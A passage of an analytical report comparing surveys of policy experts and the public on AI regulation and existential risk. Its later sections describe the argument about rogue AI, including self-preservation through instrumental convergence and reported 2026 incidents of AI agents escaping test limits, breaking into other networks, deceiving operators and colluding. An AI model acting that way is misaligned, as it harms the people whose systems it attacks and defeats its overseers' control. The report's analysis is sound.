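Povaddo could make a similar comparison without another survey by recalculating the 2024 result for American and European respondents only and publishing it next to the 2026 result, with the wording of both questions. In 2024, Povaddo offered the full questionnaire on its website, so that year's wording should already be public. If 200 of the 301 people in 2024 were American or European, the margin of error on an eight-point rise would be 6.3 points, slightly wider than before.

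## Do other policy experts and the public say the same?

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, surveyed policy experts about AI at almost the same time as Povaddo. It collected answers from 30 April to 16 June 2026, starting three days before Povaddo announced its results. The CFR survey confirms Povaddo's findings less than newspaper readers might assume.

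### What the foreign policy experts predicted

CFR emailed its survey to its individual and corporate members and to the members of its network of foreign policy institutes. Of the 362 people who responded, 237 answered all four sections and 119 stopped after the first two. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal present the results as experts' expectations and do not treat the respondents as a representative sample.

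About 230 respondents gave details about themselves. Of these, 84% were based in North America and 5%, or about a dozen people, in Europe, so the survey is almost no guide to European opinion. Forty-one per cent were 65 or older. A third worked in the private sector outside AI, 12% in national government and 10% for AI labs or infrastructure companies. The largest professional group, 28%, specialised in international relations or security, a field close to that of the national security practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). While 73% rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five out of five, 39% did so for technical developments in AI.

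In *AI and the Next Global Order*, a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), respondents predicted how well regulators, courts and other domestic institutions "in different countries" will have kept pace with AI by 2035. The five answers ran from "badly lagging" to "broadly keeping pace", with a neutral one in the middle. Only 5% expected institutions to keep pace, which is about 12 people if everyone who finished the survey answered. CFR wrote in its summary that almost all respondents agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI, but they were predicting the situation in 2035, and the other 95% includes anyone who chose the neutral answer.

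The 5% is therefore a forecast about many countries, whereas Povaddo's respondents were apparently judging how governments were already doing. Someone could think the US government was coping well enough in 2026 and still expect AI to overwhelm it by 2035. Brandt and Segal compare the 5% with a March 2026 survey in which 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, but those Americans were also judging the present.

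The experts were pessimistic about international rules too. More than 80% expected AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than coherent. On a scale where 100 meant all major countries followed common, enforceable rules, the median answer was 29. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% thought the same of a binding treaty. Respondents rated seven possible events separately, so the Council on Foreign Relations overstated the result when it called an accident the most likely trigger for change.

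CFR never asked whether AI should be regulated. Its respondents listed "regulatory capture", in which companies gain control over the bodies meant to oversee them, among their main worries. People with that worry presumably want regulators to do something, but the survey can't show whether nine in ten CFR members would agree with Povaddo's respondents. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the work. CFR takes no institutional position on policy, and its question about institutions doesn't obviously favour one answer, although the next question presupposed an "institutional adaptation gap".

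### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

An older survey had a question much closer to Povaddo's. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked elected officials in American counties, cities and townships whether AI should be regulated. They surveyed 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, in November 2022.

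Support for regulation rose 18 points, from 56% to 74%, well beyond the margin of error of about 5.7 points for that change. Most of the increase came from Republicans, whose support rose from 43% to 68%, while Democrats' support rose from 75% to 84%. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16.

A larger share of Democrats in the 2023 sample does not appear to explain the rise. Assuming every official belonged to one of the two parties, the published figures imply that Democrats made up about 41% of the sample in 2022 and 38% in 2023. The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's long-term effects. In 2022, 37% expected them to be positive and 35% expected them to be negative. In 2023, those shares were 22% and 55%.

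The study is dated, because the officials answered before Joe Biden's executive order on AI, the EU's AI Act, and most of the progress that people were reacting to in 2026. But it shows that policymakers' support for regulation can rise by 18 points in about a year, which makes a figure of 90% in 2026 easier to believe. It also shows that nine in ten policymakers don't automatically agree that "AI should be regulated", since a quarter of these officials did not agree in 2023.

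Support varied widely between measures. Eighty per cent favoured stricter data privacy rules and 72% favoured rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but only 52% wanted audits of AI used in hiring. On a universal basic income as a response to AI, 24% were in favour and 58% were against.

County and township officials fit Povaddo's definition of people who shape policy in their daily work, but few dealt with AI. Fifty-seven per cent thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and fifty-two per cent felt too poorly informed to make them. The researchers worked at Uppsala, Harvard and Syracuse universities and at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, which studies AI.

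### Two waves of the American public

The two Annenberg surveys are the best benchmark for the general public's views, because Annenberg used a probability sample and has no evident stake in AI policy. The first survey ended about six weeks before Povaddo's announcement.

The share of adults who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% in that wave to 68% in the second, which ran from 16 June to 19 July 2026. In the second wave, 22% said "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". The Annenberg Public Policy Center estimated the rise at 2.5 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 7.2. Most respondents, 1,241 people, took part in both waves, and their average rise was 3.4 points, with a range that just included zero. The share of all adults saying "too little" may therefore have risen slightly over the spring, or may not have changed.

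Majorities in both parties said "too little". In the second wave, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's release on the first wave, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, gives 72% for independents, while the full tables give 61%. The figures may differ because the tables count people who did not state a party as independents.

A general question about whether AI must be regulated at all would hide most of this disagreement. In the second wave, 92% of Democrats and 89% of Republicans answered either "too little" or "about the right amount", so the parties might look almost identical on the general question. But they were 22 points apart on whether there should be more regulation. If Povaddo asked the general question, its nine-in-ten figure could hide a similar disagreement among American policy professionals.

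Annenberg's respondents were less sure about who should regulate AI. In the first wave, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and a third did not know.

### Forcing a choice

People can support regulation in the abstract because the question does not mention what they would have to give up. In an online survey on 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute tried to address this by having 1,007 likely voters choose between two policies. It presented most options with the strongest objection to each.

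Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, with 14% unsure. They also preferred the standards to a ban on more powerful AI systems, by 66% to 21%. Between the ban and no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. The ban would last only until research proved such systems safe, which probably made it easier to choose.

The institute, a think tank devoted to AI, has a stake in the result. It introduced itself to the public with a poll on the same theme, in which 56% of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). It titled a report *The AI Safety Majority* and probably wanted to find such a majority, so its wording deserves a closer look.

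In the question that offered a choice between standards and no regulation, the standards option mentioned guardrails against AI-made bioweapons and against systems that evade human control. The no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity. Neither option clearly suited voters who wanted light rules or who thought companies should just pay for the harm they cause. The 78% shows that few Americans want AI left entirely alone, but it doesn't show that they have weighed a particular law.

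Support was even higher, from 82% to 86%, when the institute asked voters to agree or disagree with three statements about control. One was that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Support was lower when the alternative was milder oversight. Sixty-five per cent preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, and 62% preferred standards led by government to standards led by companies. The weakest result among the institute's eight questions about federal oversight was 59% in favour and 23% against, on national-security testing. The respondents came from opt-in panels, whose problems are unlikely to make a minority view appear to lead by that much.

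Other pollsters have found much the same when their questions mention a drawback of regulation. Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. About 80% favored keeping the rules, 9% preferred faster development, and 11% were unsure. Support was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. Gallup did not specify which rules, so respondents could imagine whichever ones seemed sensible to them.

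In a Fox News poll published on 28 May 2026, the same month as Povaddo's survey, 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% thought it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Urgency is not the same as priority, though, and *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority that September.

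### Do voters think governments are falling short?

Reuters and Ipsos asked about this most directly, in a six-day poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October 2026. According to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 57% said the Trump administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Most Democrats (80%) and Republicans (61%) supported stricter government regulation.

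Four weeks before the midterm elections, a third of Republicans criticised the Republican administration over AI, according to a Taiwanese account of the poll, 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Many Democrats would have faulted the administration on almost any subject by then, but Congress did nearly as badly as the president, which suggests that dislike of Donald Trump is only part of the explanation. Worry about jobs may be another part. Eighty-four per cent of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration.

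Reuters and Ipsos have no obvious stake in AI regulation. Their poll a year earlier, in August 2025, found less support for regulation than most other polls did. In it, 68% of Americans agreed that the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 61% agreed that it should do so for economic stability, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

### How fast is too fast?

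Five national polls, with results from 55% to 77%, measure views on the pace of AI. This is slightly different from measuring support for regulation, though the polls are sometimes read that way. A person can think AI is moving too fast but still think a law would make things worse, or that companies should slow down voluntarily.

News organisations sponsored or co-sponsored four of the polls, and Quinnipiac University ran the fifth. None of these organisations has an evident stake in AI policy. The highest and lowest results came from polls about a week apart in the second half of September 2026, so events are unlikely to explain the 22-point difference.

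The wording of the questions can probably explain why Quinnipiac found more support for stopping or slowing AI development than CBS News and YouGov did. CBS News and YouGov asked what American companies should do about the speed of AI research and development. Twelve per cent said stop and 43% said slow down, while 37% wanted to keep the current pace. Quinnipiac offered similar choices, but its options to stop or slow down included the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which gave respondents a good reason to choose them. The other options came with no reason. Thirty per cent chose to stop and 47% to slow down, while only 14% preferred the current pace.

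The remaining three polls asked people about the pace of AI development rather than about a policy. Seventy-one per cent told The Economist and YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said it was developing too fast. A Fox News poll put the figure at 59% in January, before a series of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. These figures are weak evidence of a rise from January to October, because the questions differed and CBS found a lower figure than Fox eight months later.

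Democrats were more worried than Republicans in every poll that published a party breakdown. The difference was 10 points in the Fox poll and 27 in the CBS poll. As Hendrix noted, more than half of Republicans in three of these four polls thought AI was moving too fast; in the CBS poll, 41% did.

The AP-NORC poll also suggests that people can want rules for AI without trusting politicians to write them. Eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control, but they had little confidence in either party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

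### Europeans and an independent watchdog

Povaddo also surveyed Europeans. The largest comparable study of the European public is about as old as Povaddo's first survey. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. It gives the survey's date as spring 2024 in one place and as 2024 and 2025 in another, so the survey came before most of the political argument of 2026.

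The researchers asked whether respondents supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. A majority did in every country, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. This is consistent with a separately reported figure of 89% support for independent regulation in Britain.

British respondents may have wanted an authority because they did not have one, since the UK left AI to its existing sector regulators. Some Italians may have thought the EU's new law would be enough. The survey can't confirm this, and national differences in trust would explain the results equally well. The word "independent" is also appealing, and support would probably have been lower if the question had described a new government agency and given its budget.

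Sacchi and Buzzelli also report that support for strict rules depended on how AI affected jobs. Respondents most favoured strict regulation of AI at work when it destroyed jobs without raising profits, and favoured it much less when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the effect appeared across the political spectrum. A single percentage for support for "regulation" therefore averages over very different situations. Academics at four research institutions designed the survey. Sacchi and Buzzelli recommend regulation that protects workers and see it as an opportunity for progressive parties.

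A second study, by Helberger and colleagues, covered six countries in 2025 and found that citizens did not favour deregulation or unchecked AI innovation. The researchers criticise the European Commission's turn from rights towards competitiveness and argue that politicians had left citizens out of the debate. Their position doesn't discredit the survey, but people can oppose deregulation without wanting any new rules, so the finding is weaker evidence of public support for more regulation.

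### The results side by side

| Survey | Population and sample | Date | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Povaddo | 301 policy professionals (unconfirmed), US and Europe | Before May 2026 | AI must be regulated (as reported) | Nine in ten |
| Povaddo | 301 policy professionals, worldwide | March to April 2024 | AI needs more regulation | 82% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | About 237 foreign policy experts, mostly North American | April to June 2026 | Will institutions have kept pace by 2035? | 5% yes |
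| Hatz and colleagues | 504 local US elected officials | May to June 2023 | Should AI be regulated? | 74% yes |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adults | February to March 2026 | Has government done too little, too much or the right amount? | 65% too little |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 US adults | June to July 2026 | Same question | 68% too little |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters | June 2026 | Mandatory standards or no regulation? | 78% to 8% |
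| Reuters/Ipsos, in Ipsos | US adults | August 2025 | Government should regulate AI for public safety | 68% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in International Business Times | US registered voters | September to October 2026 | Are AI's risks taken seriously enough? | 57% fault the administration, 54% Congress |
| Five polls, in Hendrix | 1,005 to 2,140 US adults or voters each | January to October 2026 | Is AI too fast, or should it slow down or stop? | 55% to 77% |
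| Sacchi and Buzzelli | 24,493 people in 11 countries | From spring 2024 | Independent authority for generative AI | About 60% to over 80% |
| Helberger and colleagues | Citizens of six countries | 2025 | Deregulation of AI | Not in favour |

### Are policy professionals keener, or was their question easier?

The reported figure for policy professionals is 90%, against 65% or 68% for the public, but the surveys asked different questions. When Americans were asked something closer to "must AI be regulated?", agreement ranged from 68% in the 2025 Ipsos poll to the 97% that Public Citizen cited for the idea that AI safety should be subject to rules. Povaddo's figure is within that range. Since the public's answers alone vary by 29 points, the difference in questions could easily explain the gap between the professionals and the public.

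Some of the gap between policy professionals and the public could also be because more of the public is undecided. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between standards and no regulation, 14% were unsure, and 91% of the rest chose standards. Policy professionals are probably less likely to answer "don't know", so their support could reach nine in ten even if those with an opinion split the same way as the public.

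The better evidence for a real difference is from 2024, when 82% of Povaddo's respondents said that AI needed *more* regulation. That is 17 points above Annenberg's first wave, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points on the gap. But Povaddo's respondents reacted to a statement, while Annenberg's could choose "about the right amount". For wording alone to explain the gap, about two-thirds of the Americans who chose that middle answer would have had to agree with Povaddo's statement if shown it. Some surely would have. The general tendency to agree with statements might account for 5 points, but the other 12 would still require nearly half of the middle group to agree. That seems too many, since they had not chosen "too little" when it was offered.

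Party doesn't explain the gap either. Even if every policy professional had been a Democrat and had thought like other Democrats, Annenberg's figures would predict only 77% to 80%. Experience with AI would tend to narrow the gap. Fifty-five per cent of CFR's experts used chatbots and similar tools every day at work, while 16% of the public used AI almost daily in the summer of 2026. In Annenberg's second wave, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who never used AI.

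Povaddo's respondents and the public differ more in how they feel about the technology. In 2024, 78% of Povaddo's respondents thought that AI's potential benefits outweighed its risks. In the summer of 2026, only 18% of Americans told Annenberg that they expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, while 39% expected a negative one. The years and questions differ, and Povaddo's sample included people from more optimistic countries, but wording is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap may be specific to Povaddo's panel, since the local officials, who also make policy, were as pessimistic in 2023 as the public was later.

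That optimism makes the 82% more surprising. Among the few Americans who expected AI's impact to be very positive, only 43% said the government had done too little, and 53% thought it had done about the right amount. Povaddo's hopeful professionals, by contrast, mostly wanted more regulation. They may have more faith in regulation because many of them work on it. A lobbyist or a ministry official can say "AI needs more regulation" as a routine professional judgement, without being particularly alarmed about AI.

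Policy professionals were probably somewhat keener on further regulation than the public, at least in 2024, though the reported nine in ten adds little evidence of this. There is no sign of a gap in how the two groups judge their governments' performance. Sixty-eight per cent of Povaddo's 2024 respondents called their country's AI laws insufficient, and two years later the same share of Americans said their government had done too little.

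## What does calling AI an existential threat mean, and how many experts do so?

People can want AI regulated without thinking that it could end humanity. Four in ten of Povaddo's American respondents reportedly went further and called it an existential threat, but the wording of their question is unknown. Pollsters who write about this subject often run together four different questions:

- Could AI threaten humanity at all?
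- How probable is that?
- Is it your greatest worry about AI?
- Should it guide policy now?

A congressional aide who works on health policy might think AI could threaten humanity because someone could use it to design a terrible virus. She might put the chance at 2% by 2050. Her greatest worry about AI could still be that insurers will use it to reject claims, which she expects much sooner. She might also want Congress to require safety tests for new models now, because tests are cheap compared with even a 2% chance of disaster.

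A pollster who asked whether AI could be an existential threat would count her among the people who see one. The pollster would leave her out when reporting the share who give at least a 5% chance, or when asking for people's greatest worry, but would include her again on the policy question. Her answers are consistent because they respond to different questions.

A colleague of hers could put the chance at 20% and still oppose any slowdown because he thinks China would get ahead. Hendrix reported that Donald Trump made that argument about China in September 2026, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

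Polls of the public give very different results depending on the question. In the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity. When the research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years, just over a third included AI development, according to GZERO Media. That third includes people worried about jobs or fake videos, so the share thinking of extinction must have been smaller.

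### What national security practitioners expect

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked one group of people several of these questions. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 US national security practitioners completed its survey. Most (87%) had worked for the US government, and some were retired generals or former under secretaries.

According to a summary by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), 40% of the experts surveyed gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050. In the full report, 26% gave at least a 10% chance. Such a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction. Ten million people are about one in 800 of those alive today, and the Covid-19 pandemic probably killed more. When IST asked about human extinction within 50 years, a majority put the chance below 1%.

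According to IST's full report, respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate beyond human control within ten years. The summary instead gives 33% as the share of respondents who expected this. A median of 33% means that no more than half can have thought loss of control more likely than not. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so about a quarter of respondents thought it at least 75% likely. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that IST's director for AI security policy said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, but that describes only a minority of them.

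The summary also describes the event more strictly than the full report, adding that people would have no way to regain control. An AI agent that escaped from a test and spent two days in another company's network would arguably have operated outside human control, but only temporarily. Respondents may well have had such temporary failures in mind. Someone who gave a 33% chance of losing control within ten years and less than a 1% chance of extinction within 50 must think humanity would survive at least 97% of such losses of control.

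More respondents worried about misuse of AI than about loss of control. When IST asked them to rank their top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Only 39% included the gradual handover of human decisions to AI, the same share as for security flaws in AI systems. But misuse could also kill millions of people, so someone who ranks it first may be just as afraid of a catastrophe as someone who fears rogue AI.

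IST asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five per cent of respondents set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name one. IST stressed that 61% of those who also estimated the actual risk put it at or above their own limit. But only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, and the 61% includes 16% who chose the same range for the risk and the limit. The remaining 45%, or about 25 people, clearly thought the risk was too high.

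IST found its respondents through professional networks and their recommendations, and warned that people who consider AI an important policy issue were probably overrepresented. Its partner and funder on the project, the Future of Life Institute, has campaigned for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists agree that it can be built safely. The results therefore probably overstate concern among national security officials as a whole, which makes the low estimates of extinction risk more striking.

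### Why only 3% of AI researchers named extinction

A much larger survey seems to point the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, reports the answers of 4,260 researchers from June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, of whom 7.6% started the survey and fewer finished it. In response to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team classed 3.4% of these answers, about 126, as worries about existential risk.

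A pollster who asks whether AI is an existential threat suggests the idea to respondents. The UCL researchers instead asked an open question, with no list of answers, and so learned what came to mind first. Their result is good evidence that most AI researchers in 2024 were not preoccupied with extinction.

A question about respondents' greatest worry can't show how many of them thought extinction possible, or how probable they thought it was. Only 7.1% named jobs, but that doesn't mean the other 93% thought jobs were safe. Most homeowners would probably name the roof or the mortgage as their greatest worry about the house, but they still insure it against fire. Answers to such a question also vary widely. The UCL team sorted them into about 50 categories, and even the most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%.

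The size of each category depends on how the researchers defined it. They counted "alignment and control", the problem of making AI act in line with human values, separately from existential risk, at 4.0%. Other categories covered advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these four categories to existential risk gives 12%, slightly more than malicious use. That is an upper limit, because one answer could count in up to three categories, and some of these worries had little to do with extinction. For example, one person in the alignment category was worried about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it served human interests.

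Karanam, the survey's main coder, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Karanam still concluded that such fears were a small part of the whole, which is a fair conclusion about what people worry about *most*.

A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked researchers to estimate a probability instead. Of the 2,778 published AI researchers surveyed, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, as Field noted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). AI Impacts and UCL recruited from much the same profession less than a year apart, but UCL's figure was about 3%. The gap more likely reflects the different questions they asked than a collapse in opinion between the surveys.

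O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey because it treated researchers as forecasters and came from an organisation that focuses on existential risk. They have a point, since skill at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting the fate of humanity. But even a poor forecast shows what the forecaster believes. The UCL team also has its own preference, for policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public rather than on speculative future ones.

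### Tools or agents

Field's own survey was meant to find out why AI experts disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded, roughly one in ten. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements, which are compatible because people can take a risk seriously and still think others exaggerate it.

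Field found two clusters of beliefs among experts. Those in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Those in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

One of the main questions behind the disagreement is whether people could always turn off a rogue AI. If they could, most rogue AI scenarios would end quickly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the statement that we can always just turn off AI systems that misbehave, while academics averaged 2.9.

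Safety researchers doubt that an off switch would work, partly because of instrumental convergence, the idea that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has more resources. A sufficiently capable system might therefore resist being turned off, even if its designers gave it a harmless goal and never intended it to protect itself. Sixty-three per cent of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name.

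The evidence is weak for Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from not knowing such arguments. People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, rather than the other way round. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the study. They knew the vocabulary and were worried, so they could have produced much of the correlation by themselves.

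Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The texts barely changed respondents' opinions. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had some effect, but having about 20 people read each text for a few minutes is a weak test. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what AI will become.

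### What moves the public to act

The public can also believe in a danger without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed each of 1,063 people 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

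Jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. It did slightly better among 18- to 24-year-olds, for whom it ranked fourth.

This method produces a ranking, so one theme had to come last even if all six moved people. Each theme had only three messages, so a single odd one could lower its result, as a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did for mental health. Existential risk did consistently poorly across age groups, which makes unlucky wording a less likely explanation, but other messages might have done better.

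Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether people believed in the threat. They cite polls in which around 60% of the public was concerned about losing control of AI, so many people apparently share the fear without finding it a reason to act. They suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to something that has never happened. Those explanations are plausible, but the test could not distinguish them from the simpler explanation that many people think extinction is unlikely. The researchers take the risk seriously and want the public to press for regulation, so they had no obvious reason to want existential risk to come last. This makes the result more credible.

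### The argument over whether the threat is real

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, argue that intelligent machines could endanger human civilisation. The usual argument about rogue AI is that developers will build systems more capable than people, those systems will act in ways nobody intended, and people won't stop them in time, which will lead to extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

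A good deal of evidence from 2026 supports the early steps. The AI Policy Institute noted in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Even at the slower rate, that length grows almost elevenfold every two years. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos to vetted partners because the model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software.

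AI agents had broken out of the limits set for them and attacked real systems, according to disclosures in July and August. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to IST, the incidents showed that AI could carry out a hack from start to finish, deceive human operators and collude in secret. IST's survey had closed just before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, so respondents didn't know about it when they gave their estimates.

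Such systems may be hard to stop. IST asked respondents with relevant expertise whether operators could regain control of an AI agent that exceeded its limits in a cyber operation. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on the system's setup.

Some people building AI share the concern. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Sacchi and Buzzelli report that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and warned that self-improving AI systems could escape meaningful human control. Coxon, quoted by TheWrap, said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt that they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He was answering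 the common objection that developers can't really believe AI is this dangerous if they keep building it.

The sceptics include Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, who in 2023 put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, and O'Donovan and colleagues interpret their survey the same way. On this view, the harm comes mainly from how people and companies use AI, so regulators should focus on those uses.

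The best sceptical argument is that breaking into a computer network is a long way from killing everyone. One of IST's respondents argued similarly that designing a biological weapon's pathogen matters much less than being able to grow, store and spread it. None of the 2026 incidents showed that an AI system could do those things or survive a determined effort to shut it down. IST also distinguished an actual adversary from a "confused" model optimising for a benchmark score. Still, a human attacker could supply the laboratory, and 70% of the respondents who answered IST's questions on biological weapons thought that AI already made such weapons a meaningfully greater risk or would within three years.

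Sceptics also point out that current AI makes mistakes, and several of IST's respondents called it too unreliable for security work. This argument is weaker than it used to be, because AI is improving quickly and even an unreliable system can be dangerous if it has access to real networks. The argument that people can turn AI off is also somewhat weaker than it was, because they first have to notice that something is wrong.

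The incidents of 2026 make it hard to deny that AI systems can act against their operators' wishes and cause real damage. Whether such behaviour could lead to extinction is still a matter of judgement. Estimates of the risk range from LeCun's figure to the 99% given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A range that wide suggests that nobody can reliably calculate the probability.

People who agree on the probability can still disagree about policy. A researcher at the Mila AI institute in Montreal argued in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. The arithmetic can support this even if the risk is small, since a 1% chance of losing all 8 billion people amounts, on average, to 80 million deaths. But that result depends on the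 1% estimate, which nobody can check, and precautions have drawbacks too. Meyer warned in 2023 that strict rules could leave only big companies able to train large models. This is a good reason to choose precautions carefully rather than take none.

### What the American four in ten can mean

Povaddo's figure could be low, ordinary or astonishing, depending on which question its respondents answered.

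| If Povaddo asked about | Nearest result elsewhere | Four in ten would be |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 61% of Americans said AI could threaten humanity, in Meyer | Low |
| Probability | 40% of practitioners gave at least a 5% chance of 10 million deaths, in Institute for Security and Technology | Ordinary |
| Greatest worry | 3.4% of AI researchers named existential risk, in O'Donovan and colleagues | Astonishing |
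| Policy | 45% of 56 practitioners put the risk above their own limit, in Institute for Security and Technology | Ordinary |

IST's 40% and Povaddo's measure different things, though both groups consist largely of Americans who work on policy. IST's respondents estimated the chance of a disaster that nearly everyone would survive, and most of them thought extinction very unlikely. If Povaddo's respondents had similar views, many of those who called AI an existential threat probably meant that it could do very grave harm, or that extinction was possible but improbable. Povaddo's figure therefore doesn't show that four in ten American policy professionals expect AI to end humanity. The figure is also approximate, because the sample included so few Americans.

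There is no public European figure to compare it with, though Povaddo's paid report may contain one.

Other surveys don't supply the missing European figure. IST's respondents were all based in the United States. In the UCL survey, 29% of the researchers lived in the European Union and 11% worked in the UK, but the published list of worries combines all countries. The UCL team found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers in the UK and the rest. In a survey of nearly 14,000 members of the public described by Social Europe, continental Europeans were less likely than Americans to say that AI's effects were already negative. But people can be pleased with AI so far and still fear what comes next, so the European share could be higher or lower than four in ten.

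## Were governments in the US and Europe falling short?

The share of Povaddo's respondents who thought governments were falling short is unknown, but that claim can be checked against the laws in force at the time. When the firm announced its survey on 3 May 2026, the United States had no federal law that set safety duties for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union had such a law but could not yet fine those developers under it. By December the EU had begun to enforce its law, while the US government still relied on voluntary testing.

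A government can fall short by having no rules, or by having rules that demand too little, come too late, go unenforced or address the wrong things. These complaints can conflict. A lobbyist who thinks Europe's AI law is misguided and a consumer advocate who thinks it is overdue could both tell a pollster that their government was falling short, even though a delay would please the lobbyist and infuriate the advocate.

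### American law in early May 2026

Congress had passed no general AI law. Federal laws on fraud, hacking, discrimination and consumer protection applied to AI companies as they did to everyone else, but none of them required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

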